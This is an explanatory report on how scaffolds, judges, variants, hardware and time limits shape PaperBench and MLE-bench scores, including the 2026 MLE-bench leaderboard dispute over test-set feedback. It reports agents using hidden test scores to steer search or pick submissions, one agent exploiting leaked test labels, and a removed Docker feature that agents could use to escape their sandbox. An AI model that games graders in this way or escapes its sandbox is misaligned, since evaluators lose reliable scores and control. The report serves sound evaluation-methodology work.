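Some of these choices mattered a lot in the 2025 experiments by Starace and colleagues. Besides the A10 GPU and the 12 hours, the main setup gave each agent web access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's API, in case a paper's experiments needed a commercial model. Time spent retrying failed requests to the agent's own language model did not count toward the 12-hour limit, so rate limits used up little of the agent's time. Most models made three attempts at each paper, and o3-mini graded the attempts.

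### Changing the scaffold and the time limit

The scaffold in that setup, BasicAgent, let the model end its run whenever it chose. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, either because it considered the replication complete or because it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the run and asks the model for only the next step each time. They also gave o1 an extended run of 36 hours. The table shows the replication scores and how the agents did on each type of requirement:

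| Agent | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Replication score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Human experts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

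Claude scored 7.8 points higher than o1 with BasicAgent but 8.3 points lower with IterativeAgent, on the same hardware and with the same time limit and judge. IterativeAgent changed both the option to stop and the prompts, so the experiment can't show which change lowered Claude's score. Starace and colleagues suspect the prompts, which seemed to suit OpenAI's models better. They think Claude might beat o1's 24.4% if BasicAgent had no option to stop, but they did not test this.

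All of o1's gain came from writing more of the required code, and o1 did no better at getting the code to run. Tripling the time limit then added only 1.6 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, and none of that came from better code. In hourly snapshots of the long run, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

The effect of the scaffold does not carry over to newer models. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the developers of MARS) tested both scaffolds with two newer models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.3% with BasicAgent and 20.6% with IterativeAgent, and GLM-5 scored 22.6% and 22.4%. The main difference was in cost. A GLM-5 run cost $4.90 per paper with BasicAgent and $54.90 with IterativeAgent. Scores on single papers still changed a lot. With Gemini, switching to IterativeAgent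 cut the score on one paper from 24.5% to 3.1% and raised it on another from 20.9% to 45.1%.

### Code-Dev: grading code without running it

Full PaperBench runs are expensive, so Starace and colleagues released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips running the submission and grades only the Code Development requirements. The agent usually doesn't need a GPU, and the cost of grading falls from about $66 to $10 per paper.

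Code-Dev keeps 3,674 of the 8,316 leaves (44%), but the share varies widely by paper. It keeps 872 of 921 (95%) for a paper on what language models forget during further training, and 126 of 1,963 (6%) for a paper on neural networks that solve physical equations.

On Code-Dev, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. In the full run, it met 43.3% of the Code Development requirements by weight, so its code was no better on Code-Dev. The 19-point gap exists because Code-Dev leaves out the requirements that o1 nearly always failed.

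Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results on the two variants:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5

For o1's average this gives 0.45 × 43.4 + 5 = 24.5, almost exactly the measured 24.4. This match is little evidence of how well the line predicts, because a line fitted by least squares, the usual method, always passes through the average of its data and so would get o1's average about right anyway.

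The correlation between Code-Dev scores and full scores was only 0.48, so differences in Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores (0.48 squared is 0.23). o1's full scores varied between papers with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a prediction of a single paper's full score from its Code-Dev score would typically be off by nine or ten points.

Other agents pose a further problem, because the line reflects how often o1 got its code to run. The next table applies it to other agents, using their Code Development scores from full runs in place of Code-Dev scores:

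| Agent | Code score | Full score predicted by the line | Actual full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 20.9% | 21.0% |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7% | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| A hypothetical perfect agent | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The line works for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, like o1, rarely got its code to run, but it predicts twice the true score for GPT-4o. It also can't predict more than 50% for any agent, so it must fail for agents that both write the code and run it successfully. Current agents are probably much better than o1 was at running their code, in which case the line would underestimate their full scores. The size of the error is unknown because there seem to be no published results for a current agent on both variants.

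### Changing the judge

Starace and colleagues compared five models as judges on the submissions that people had graded by hand:

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Its F1 score was 0.94 on Result Match requirements, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. Code-Dev scores are based only on Code Development requirements, the type this judge grades least reliably.

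A new judge can also see different evidence. When a submission is too long for the judge's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads as much of the top ten as fits. A model with a larger window may therefore read code that o3-mini would have skipped.

Random grading errors, including those from the judge's non-determinism, partly cancel out over thousands of leaves. A consistently strict or lenient judge is a more serious problem because it moves every score in the same direction. *RECLAIM* (2026), a paper on whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, cites an extreme case from outside PaperBench. Depending on the judging model, the share of the AI-Researcher system's papers rated comparable to human work ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%.

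PaperBench's narrow yes-or-no requirements leave less room for such disagreement. For the PaperBench tasks in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko switched the judge from o3 to GPT-6 Luna, a newer and much cheaper model, but kept the judge's code, prompts and context limit the same. On the two submissions that both models graded, they agreed on 97% of the leaves, and their scores differed by 5.6 points on one submission and 0.7 on the other. Two submissions are too few to estimate the typical difference, but they show that scores can differ by several points even when judges agree on nearly every leaf, because a few leaves may carry a lot of weight.

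The judge may also explain an odd result in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash with BasicAgent scored 19.3%, below the 21.0% that the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got in 2025, even though Gemini had 24 hours instead of 12. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and it may be stricter than o3-mini, the judge used in 2025. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different GPUs and possibly different versions of the scaffold. Grading the same submissions with both judges would show whether GPT-5.4 is stricter, but no one seems to have published such a test.

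Inspect Evals advises teams to keep the same judge model. Ideally, they should also keep the judge's context limit and the way it uses the rubric the same. Starace and colleagues also tried a cheaper method in which the judge gives one score to a whole branch of the rubric instead of grading each leaf. It cut the cost tenfold and was only slightly less accurate on one submission, but did badly on some others. A team could use this method and still correctly report o3-mini as its judge.

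### Fewer papers, and the human baseline

Many reports cover only some of PaperBench's 20 papers, which differ greatly in difficulty. With IterativeAgent, o1's average score on a paper ranged from 9.8% to 46.6%. It averaged 33% on the ten papers where it did best and 16% on the other ten. Using only ten papers chosen at random would typically move its overall score of 24.4% by about 2.4 points, and using only three would move it by about 6. But teams tend to pick papers that are cheap or convenient to run, and these could be easier or harder than the rest.

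The 48-hour human baseline of 41.4% covers three papers. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week they continued only the best attempt at each paper. One of those four attempts ended after 24 hours, so the baseline excludes that paper. On the other three, o1 scored 26.6%.

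The people and the agent worked under similar conditions, but not identical ones:

- The human figure uses the best of three attempts, while agents' scores are averages. Taking o1's best run on each of the 20 papers would raise its score from 24.4% to 29.8%.
- Participants worked on the papers they were most confident about replicating, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.
- In four attempts the participants had an A100, because no A10 was available. Starace and colleagues expect this to have made little difference, since every submission still had to run on an A10 for grading.

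The first two differences favour the human participants and probably inflate their lead. The result also depends on the time limit. o1 was ahead in the early hours, when the participants may still have been reading the paper, and they overtook it after 24 hours.

*DeepCode* (2025) reports that a coding agent beat these experts on the same three papers, scoring 75.9% on average against their 72.4%. But 72.4% is the experts' score on the Code Development requirements alone, so the comparison covers only how much of the required code each side wrote. On the whole task, which includes running the code and matching the paper's results, the experts scored 41.4%. Even on code development, DeepCode's 3.5-point lead is smaller than the 4.5-point uncertainty given for its score. However, the comparison uses DeepCode's average and the experts' best attempts, which makes DeepCode's result more impressive.

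### When the variant's name goes missing

*ReproAgent* (2026) contains a similar mix-up in a comparison between agents. It reports a Code-Dev score of 73.7% for its agent, just above DeepCode's 73.5%. One of its tables, labelled as a Code-Dev comparison, also lists results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent and IterativeAgent. On the three papers compared here, those results match the full-benchmark scores that Starace and colleagues published. For example, on a paper about pruning language models, the table lists 67.8% for ReproAgent and 16.6% for BasicAgent, but BasicAgent's score also counts the requirements for running the code and matching the results.

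Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent averaged 21.0% on the full benchmark and 35.4% on its Code Development requirements. ReproAgent's apparent lead of about 53 points therefore shrinks to 38 when both scores cover only code. ReproAgent also used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (per the table's caption), which may account for much of the remaining lead.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists the model's score of 63.5% under "PaperBench (CodeDev)" in its main table and confirms the variant in its appendix. However, its discussion of the results labels the same score only "PaperBench". LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, also lists the score as "PaperBench", and its description of the benchmark includes experimentation and reproducing results.

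A reader of that website could easily conclude that Kimi K2.5 had far surpassed the human experts' 41.4%. The website also names Kimi K2.5 as the leader but lists no other model. In Moonshot's own table, Claude Opus 4.5 (72.9%) and GPT-5.2 (63.7%) both scored higher than Kimi K2.5.

Those two scores come from Moonshot's own tests. The table also gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 47.1%, which Moonshot marks as published elsewhere, so its settings may differ from those used for the other three models.

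### What later reports disclose

Readers need other details besides the variant. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, describes the company's own subset, PaperBench-10. The table compares the settings of the original experiment with those disclosed in the addendum and three other later reports. AiScientist is the agent that Chen and colleagues developed.

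| Run | Variant | Papers | Hardware | Agent's time | Browsing | Judge | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original main experiment, 2025 | Full | 20 | 1 × A10 | 12 hours | Yes | o3-mini | 3 per paper |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 2025 | Not named; description fits the full version | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated | "pass@1" |
| Kimi K2.5, 2026 | Code-Dev | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
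| AiScientist, 2026 | Full | 20 | 1 × H20 | 24 hours | Official rules, which allow it | GPT-5.4 | One score per paper |
| GPT-6 Astra and two others, 2026 | Full | 3 | Rented servers, some with H100s | 5 minutes to 3.3 hours, as requested | Benchmark's usual access | GPT-6 Luna | 3 per paper, each with a different requested time |

No two rows match. Besides the original, only the report on AiScientist uses the full version and all 20 papers, and it differs from the original in GPU, time and judge.

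OpenAI chose ten papers that each need less than 10 GB of external data, but did not name them. "No browsing" is also ambiguous, because an agent without a browser may or may not be able to download packages and datasets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex set a new high among its own models. This claim is reasonable if OpenAI ran those models under the same settings, but outsiders can't compare the score with anyone else's.

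Chen and colleagues describe one H20 GPU and a 24-hour limit as "matching the standard setting". PaperBench has no standard hardware or time limit, and its original main experiment used neither an H20 nor a 24-hour limit. Their comparisons of AiScientist with BasicAgent and IterativeAgent are still sound, because they ran all three scaffolds themselves with the same models, hardware, time limit and judge. With GLM-5, AiScientist scored 33.7%, about 11 points more than either of the others. They also tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, which scored 29.5%. Grading one pass through the 20 papers cost about $832, which limited how often they could repeat the evaluation.

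A few sentences are enough to disclose Code-Dev settings well. *EvoMaster* (2026), a paper on a framework for scientific agents, lists its settings as 20 papers with 24 hours each, at most 260 turns, 8 processor cores, 32 GB of memory, web search and no GPU. It also states that missing submissions count as failures.

### The time limit for reproduction

PaperBench's second time limit covers running the finished submission before grading. It hardly mattered in 2025, when the agents' scripts took only minutes on average. By the time Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran their tests, the benchmark's instructions to agents allowed scripts to run for up to seven days on an A10. They stopped each script after four hours on an H100 and graded whatever it had produced. Six of the 19 scripts they graded reached the four-hour limit.

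An H100's peak rate is about eight times an A10's, so four hours on an H100 equal at most about 32 hours on an A10, far less than seven days. An agent that planned a two-day experiment in line with its instructions could therefore lose Execution and Result Match points. Under Code-Dev, the same submission would get full credit for its code.

These runs also show why a headline average should be reported with the number of graded runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 40.1% over four of its nine runs, Fable 5.1 averaged 35.1% over seven of nine, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 31.8% over all nine. The missing runs may have been unusually good or bad, or may have had different time requests, so these averages can't rank the three agents. Astra's 40.1% also can't be compared directly with the human experts' 41.4%, because the judge, the time allowed and the way of counting attempts all differ.

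### Running the benchmark from a different code library

A team can end up with different settings without meaning to. The version of PaperBench in Inspect Evals gives the agent 6 hours and 100 messages by default. It also tests the agent on 23 papers, because it adds three that the benchmark's creators set aside for development.

The default scaffold differs as well. The original software reminds the agent of the time limit every five steps and doesn't count time spent retrying requests to its language model. The Inspect Evals version gives no reminders and counts the retry time. The original also lets agents run Docker containers inside their own environment so that they can test their reproduction script. The Inspect Evals developers removed this feature because an agent could use it to escape its sandbox.

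Users can change the limits and select the original 20 papers, and the documentation lists most of these differences. But a report that gives only the names of the benchmark and the model would omit all of them. An agent that needs hundreds of steps to finish a replication would reach the message limit long before its 6 hours ran out.

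## The 2026 dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard

Teams publish PaperBench scores in separate reports, but MLE-bench has a single public leaderboard on the code-hosting site GitHub. To add a score, a team opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository. Anyone can comment on the request, and the maintainers can accept it. In February 2026 commenters began arguing about which scores belonged on the leaderboard, and in April the maintainers stopped accepting new scores.

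### From one table to two

The argument began in pull request 119, where hundredwz had submitted LoongFlow's score. AtrixTang objected that the agent's search used scores from the hidden test answers. On 12 February another commenter, JunnHuo, pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether other agents do the same if their teams keep the code private. JunnHuo suggested adding columns to show whether a team's code was public and whether its method avoided test-set feedback. AtrixTang replied that a label was not enough and asked for a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track.

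Joe Needham, one of the maintainers, answered that source code and full details of the method were not mandatory, though the table had a column for available code. The reply did not address test-set feedback, and Needham accepted the entry on 20 February.

By 13 March the maintainers had also accepted Disarray's entry and added a "Known Leakage" column. Disarray and LoongFlow, then in first and second place, got a tick, and every other entry got a dash. A footnote explained that the maintainers tick the column when a team itself notes that its agent used leaked test labels, and only for entries after 24 April 2025, so a dash didn't mean that anyone had checked the entry for leakage.

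The leaderboard left some cases unmarked even though developers had disclosed them. Operand's developers had reported on GitHub that their agent found and exploited test labels left in the data of a gesture-recognition competition. The footnote seems to cover this case, but Operand's entry has a dash. One competition is worth only 1.3 percentage points, so the leak has little effect on Operand's score of 39.6%.

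Pull request 130 then moved Disarray and LoongFlow to a second table, "Additional Submissions". Between 15 and 26 March, a participant opened a discussion thread, issue 138, to call for a return to one table.

The maintainers paused submissions on 24 April. Dalpha, whose Cobra Agent would have taken first place, was still waiting for a decision on pull request 129. The next day BenMyoung promised to revise the submission once the maintainers published new criteria.

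warlockee opened pull request 144 for the Orze agent on 14 May anyway, to put its result on record. It begins with a "Leaderboard Submission Disclosure", a single sentence stating that the scaffold exposes no test-set signals to the agent. The heading suggests a standard form, but the statement covers nothing else about the run.

Orze's submission reports medals in 20 of the 22 Lite competitions, or 90.9%, but its list has Spaceship Titanic, which isn't part of Lite, in place of the New York taxi-fare competition. According to warlockee, Orze got no medal for taxi fares because of an inverted score in the grader. With the correct 22 competitions, and taxi fares counted as a failure, Orze has 19 medals, or 86.4%. Readers can work this out only because warlockee listed the result for every competition, which the disclosure statement doesn't require.

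### The leaderboard in late 2026

The promised criteria do not seem to have appeared. The maintainers had also planned a second version of MLE-bench, in a different repository, to fix known faults in the competitions. They had held the fixes back to avoid invalidating existing scores, and planned a column to separate results from the two versions. The second version does not seem to have appeared either, since new papers still use the original 75 competitions, including the pizza-request competition that the maintainers say should be dropped.

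Teams have continued to publish scores in papers, so each team now decides which earlier results to include in its comparison. *Pro2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 published results beside its own. It leaves out entries that used test-set feedback, "following the official leaderboard", so it has the same gaps as the leaderboard's policy. It includes KAPSO, whose developers disclosed that its runs stop at the first medal, and all but one of Famou-Agent's scores, although the evidence on Famou-Agent is disputed.

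This choice affects which agent holds the record. Chen, Peng and colleagues report medal rates of 70.7% with 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours, from one run each, and describe the second as the highest reported on the complete benchmark. Disarray (77.8%) and Cobra Agent (79.1%) both scored higher with only 24 hours, so the claim holds only if neither score counts.

The paper's table has a column for GPU and running time, much as issue 138 had proposed for the leaderboard, but it gives no GPU for KAPSO, although issue 138 lists one H100. The paper also warns that differences in models, hardware, running time and parallelism rule out a controlled comparison.

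*Praxist* (2026), a paper on another research agent, compares only runs graded with the same software on the same pool of hardware. It makes no comparison with the public leaderboard, whose entries were produced under other conventions.

### The case for a separate table

AtrixTang argues that disclosure does not make a score valid. A team that uses the test answers can disclose this fully, but its score still won't show how well its solutions work on new data. In a shared table, readers would compare that score with scores that do measure this, regardless of any label in another column.

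*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives the statistical reason. A test score is a good estimate of performance on new data when the model and the test set are independent. For a fixed classifier tested on n examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its measured accuracy is off by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance of an error of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. For ten classifiers chosen in advance, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most 13%. But if an agent designs the tenth classifier after seeing the test scores of the first nine, the tenth is no longer independent of the test set, and the inequality doesn't directly apply. Hiding the test examples doesn't prevent this, because the scores carry information about them.

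The problem depends on how much feedback the grader gives. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* describes the Ladder, a method that updates the reported score only after a sufficiently large improvement. This allows repeated submissions without a much larger test set. MLE-bench's scoring command instead returns the exact score every time.

Separation also has a practical advantage over labels, which readers and other websites can easily drop. Disarray's website says that the product "ranks #1" on MLE-bench, without mentioning test-set feedback in that sentence. Sites that collect benchmark results can get even the model's name wrong. Steel.dev lists a top score of about 17% for AIDE with Claude 3.5, but on the official leaderboard that score belongs to AIDE with o1-preview, and AIDE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 7.6%.

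The maintainers could also have asked LoongFlow's developers to rerun the agent without test scores, but no commenter on pull request 119 suggested it. Terminal-Bench's maintainers did something similar in 2025, when a team used the wrong time limits. Rerunning LoongFlow would have been expensive, since three seeds on two GPUs would take up to 3 × 2 × 1,800 = 10,800 GPU-hours.

### The case for one table with more columns

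Issue 138 points out that the main table was never a like-for-like comparison, because its entries differ in hardware, running time and outside knowledge. The maintainers singled out test-set feedback without any experiment showing that it matters more. The issue proposes one table with the score and a column for each of these factors.

Brilliantov and colleagues have since measured one part of the effect of feedback. They ran their coding agent Malena on 14 MLE-bench competitions, with the GLM 5.2 model, one A100 and 24 hours. The agents never saw a test score. Afterwards, the researchers compared the medal rate of the submissions with the best validation scores with that of the submissions with the best test scores:

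| Setup | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% | 4.7 |
| One agent that can delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 |
| Three agents in parallel | 52.4% | 60.7% | 8.3 |
| Three parallel agents that can message each other | 33.3% | 53.0% | 19.7 |

Selecting the winner by test score can therefore add 2 to 20 points to the medal rate from the same set of solutions. Most of these medal rates are uncertain by seven to ten points either way, and 14 competitions are a small sample. Still, these gains are about as large as those from more hardware or time. AIRA2 gained 16.7 points from using eight GPUs instead of one, and PiEvolve's medal rate was 9.3 points higher with twice the time.

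These results support the claim in issue 138 about the size of the effect, at least for scaffolds that use feedback only to decide when to stop or which submission to choose. They don't cover LoongFlow's method, in which the test score also guides the search. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the effect in that case.

There is a good reason to treat feedback from the test score differently from hardware, even when both add five points. If a second GPU lets an agent train a better model, the model should also do better on new data. An extra medal won by using the test score to pick the luckiest of several equally good models is no evidence of better performance on new data. Hardware should still be disclosed, so the maintainers could separate entries that used feedback and also add the columns.

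Outside knowledge is harder to classify. An agent that finds a winning solution online may predict new data from the same competition very well, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a competition that nobody has solved.

Columns also need accurate entries. The software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench publishes a metadata file for every submission, with a tag for the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that only 61 of the 134 submissions (46%) to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's main split, had a single usable model tag. Some tags used different names for the same model, and others contained a web address. Hardware and outside knowledge are harder to record than a model's name, so free-text columns for them would probably be less reliable.

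### The case for mandatory artifacts

JunnHuo's point applies to both of the other proposals. If nobody can verify that an entry is free of test-set feedback, the maintainers can't be sure which table it belongs in or how to fill in the column. AtrixTang could object to LoongFlow in such detail only because its developers had published their code.

In March a commenter, snl3576, asked Dalpha for at least one source of evidence for its submission, saying that every other top-ten entry had published code, a technical report or logs. According to the table in issue 138, this was true of the main leaderboard. BenMyoung had already told another commenter that Dalpha had no immediate plans to release the agent's internals, because the agent was built from modules in the company's production systems. Dalpha replied to snl3576 that several other highly ranked entries did not seem to have published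 such evidence either. It then released code that the agent had written for five competitions.

BenMyoung had said that the final model for the AI4Code competition was DeBERTa-v3-large. In the released code, a commenter found that model only in three scripts that tested memory and speed, while all the training code used ModernBERT-large. Dalpha had noted that models varied between its three runs and that the released code came from just one, which may explain the difference. The commenter asked which model had produced the submitted scores, but the discussion stopped there when the pause began.

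A requirement to publish "source code" would therefore not be enough to rule out test-set feedback. Outsiders would need the version of the scaffold that ran and logs of what it received from the grader. Some companies would refuse to publish these, and a strict rule would remove their scores from the leaderboard. The maintainers could let an outside reviewer inspect the material privately, but someone would have to review every entry.

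### Did the leaderboard punish disclosure?

Issue 138 also argues that the new policy gave teams a reason to hide what they did. The maintainers moved two teams that had disclosed test-set feedback and presumed that silent teams had followed the rules. To show how much went unchecked, the post counts the evidence behind the 28 entries left in the main table, but its totals don't quite match its own list:

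| What the team published | Total given in the post | Total from its list |
|---|---|---|
| Complete code | 15 | 15 |
| Partial artifacts | 8 | 9 |
| No code | 5 | 4 |

The post describes the last group as having neither code nor a technical report, but only two entries in its list fit that description, Neo and Thesis. Two versions of MLE-STAR-Pro have a paper but no code.

These small corrections don't weaken the argument. The total of 15 entries with complete code makes the leaderboard look better than it is, because six of them are OpenAI's own from 2024. Only nine of the 22 entries from other teams had complete code.

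The list also has a column for test-set feedback. It marks 15 entries as free of feedback based on code, and six based on a paper alone. Three more have too little public information to tell. The remaining four are KAPSO and Famou-Agent's three entries. Nine entries, about a third of the main table, therefore stayed there without code to confirm that they were free of feedback.

The post doesn't mention any affiliation with a team. Its proposal would have benefited both Disarray and LoongFlow, putting Disarray back in first place and LoongFlow in fifth. Much of the evidence is public code that readers can check, but the columns reflect one person's judgement. The outside-knowledge column conflicts in places with a list from the developers of MARS.

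The individual cases support a weaker version of the incentive argument:

| Entry | What the team disclosed | Public code | Table after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Used test-set feedback | None | Separate |
| LoongFlow | Used test scores, according to AtrixTang | Complete | Separate |
| KAPSO | Stops at the first medal | Complete | Main |
| Famou-Agent | Denied using test-set feedback | Earlier version only | Main |
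| Neo, Thesis | Nothing | None | Main |

Both teams that were removed from the leaderboard had reportedly acknowledged using feedback, and no team was removed without such an acknowledgement. Disclosure didn't always lead to removal, since KAPSO's developers described the practice in their paper and kept their place. The maintainers may not have noticed, because a sentence in a paper is less visible than an objection in a pull request. Two removals can't show how the maintainers would have treated other teams, but a team could reasonably conclude from them that it was safer not to disclose.

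A simple calculation shows when silence pays. Suppose a team has used test-set feedback, and losing its place in the main table would cost it L. If it discloses the feedback, it pays L. If it stays silent, it pays only if someone finds out, which happens with probability p, and then it also pays a penalty D for having hidden it. Silence is cheaper on average when

p × (L + D) < L

If D equals L, staying silent is more advantageous than disclosing whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. That chance is probably close to zero for an entry with no public code or logs.

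The proposals affect this calculation differently. A single table with columns lowers L, because a team that discloses keeps its place. Mandatory artifacts raise p. A separate table on its own increases L without raising p.

Dalpha's experience suggests that p also depends on rank. Commenters questioned the company for weeks, and snl3576 said that one reason for requesting evidence was that Cobra Agent would take first place. A closed entry in the middle of the table is less likely to draw such scrutiny. Each new disclosure also brought Dalpha more questions, which gives other teams another reason to publish as little as possible.

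The disclosure statement in Orze's submission affects D. A team that used feedback can no longer stay silent about it and must either admit it or make a false statement, unless its method falls outside the disclosure statement's narrow wording.

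## What a report should state

Orze's disclosure statement covered only one setting, feedback from the test set. Three audits from 2026 suggest that research papers also leave out much of what readers need to compare scores.

### What papers disclose now

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had found two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. This led them to examine twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code pages in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four are older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs.

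Each paper got 1, 0.5 or 0 on five fields, for full, partial or no disclosure. These were the averages:

| Field | Main requirements for full marks | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, task subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact container image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
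| Model settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or elapsed time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by type, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the papers' overall scores | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

All eight agent benchmarks scored zero for cost. On scaffold and environment, seven got half marks and SWE-bench got none. No paper got full marks because none gave a digest of its container image. A digest is a code computed from the image's contents, so it changes whenever they do. Several papers gave only a tag, a label that can later point to a different image.

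MLE-bench scored 0.30 overall, but its zero for cost is doubtful. The web version of the paper failed to load, so the auditor used the abstract and the code page. Elapsed time counts as cost disclosure under the audit's rules, and the code page lists a running time for every leaderboard entry. With full marks for cost, MLE-bench would score 0.50.

The audit has other limits. One person scored each paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi say a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the marks. They examined the papers that introduced the benchmarks, but most published scores come from later papers by other teams.

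A bigger limitation for machine learning research agents is that none of the fields covers the GPU, network access or feedback from the grader. An image digest identifies the software, but the same image can run on an A10 or an H200. A team could therefore get full marks without disclosing several of the settings that make MLE-bench scores hard to compare.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited a larger sample of papers in which a language model grades the results. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 with five search queries fixed in advance, and sampled 320 of them. Of these, 227 used a language model as a judge to compare systems. A language model also recorded what each paper disclosed, and had to quote its evidence or answer "not stated".

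| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91.2% |
| States the number of test items | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Gives the judge's version | 38.8% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order in which the judge sees answers | 15.9% |

The text gives the sample as 227 papers, but the table's caption says 92. A person checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. Their answers on whether the evaluation was repeated differed for only one paper. They differed much more on the judge's version, which the model found in 53% of these papers and the person found in 73%, so the 38.8% in the table is uncertain. The sample isn't limited to agents, so these rates may not hold for papers that use PaperBench.

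Anand's experiments also show why a report should state the grading scheme as well as the judge's name. Anand compared a generic scheme with the benchmark's own on the same prompts from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The benchmark's scheme has a wider scale and includes some reference answers. Differences between systems explained 8.4% of the variation in scores under the benchmark's scheme and 4.8% under the generic one. The number of judges needed to reach a conventional level of reliability fell from 18 with the generic scheme to 3 with the benchmark's.

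Repeated grading can also be misleading. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated judge calls returned a stored copy of an earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. A team that reports three gradings of each submission should therefore say whether the service was returning stored replies.

The third audit covers the systems most similar to the agents on MLE-bench. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing. They found that code had been released for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Code alone doesn't show what happened in a run, as the questions about Famou-Agent made clear.

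### What the proposed standards cover

The most detailed proposal for agents is the "Harness Card" from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include one. The card has seven groups of fields:

- Execution: where the code runs, network access, time limits and step limits.
- Tools: which tools the agent has and how it learns of errors.
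- Context: what the model sees at each step and what it keeps in memory.
- Scheduling: when the agent retries, delegates or stops.
- Observability: which logs and intermediate states the team keeps.
- Verification: how the scaffold checks the agent's output.
- Governance: permissions, blocked actions and human approval.

To show why the scaffold matters, they ran three models with three scaffolds on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold gave the model its full history and raw error messages. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full scaffold added self-checks and could return to an earlier state. Each combination ran twice, with these average success rates:

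| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranked first with one of the scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues found that scores had an average variance of 18.48 across scaffolds for the same model and 2.37 across models with the same scaffold, a ratio of 7.8.

That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds they compared. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to differ. A wider range of models or a narrower range of scaffolds would lower the ratio, and they don't claim it holds generally.

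Some of the changes in ranking are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals among nine comparisons, but three depend on a lead of half a point, or one extra success in 200 attempts. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are stronger evidence that the scaffold matters. The container environment, step limit and time limit per step stayed the same throughout, so the experiment supports disclosing the scaffold but can't show how much the environment matters.

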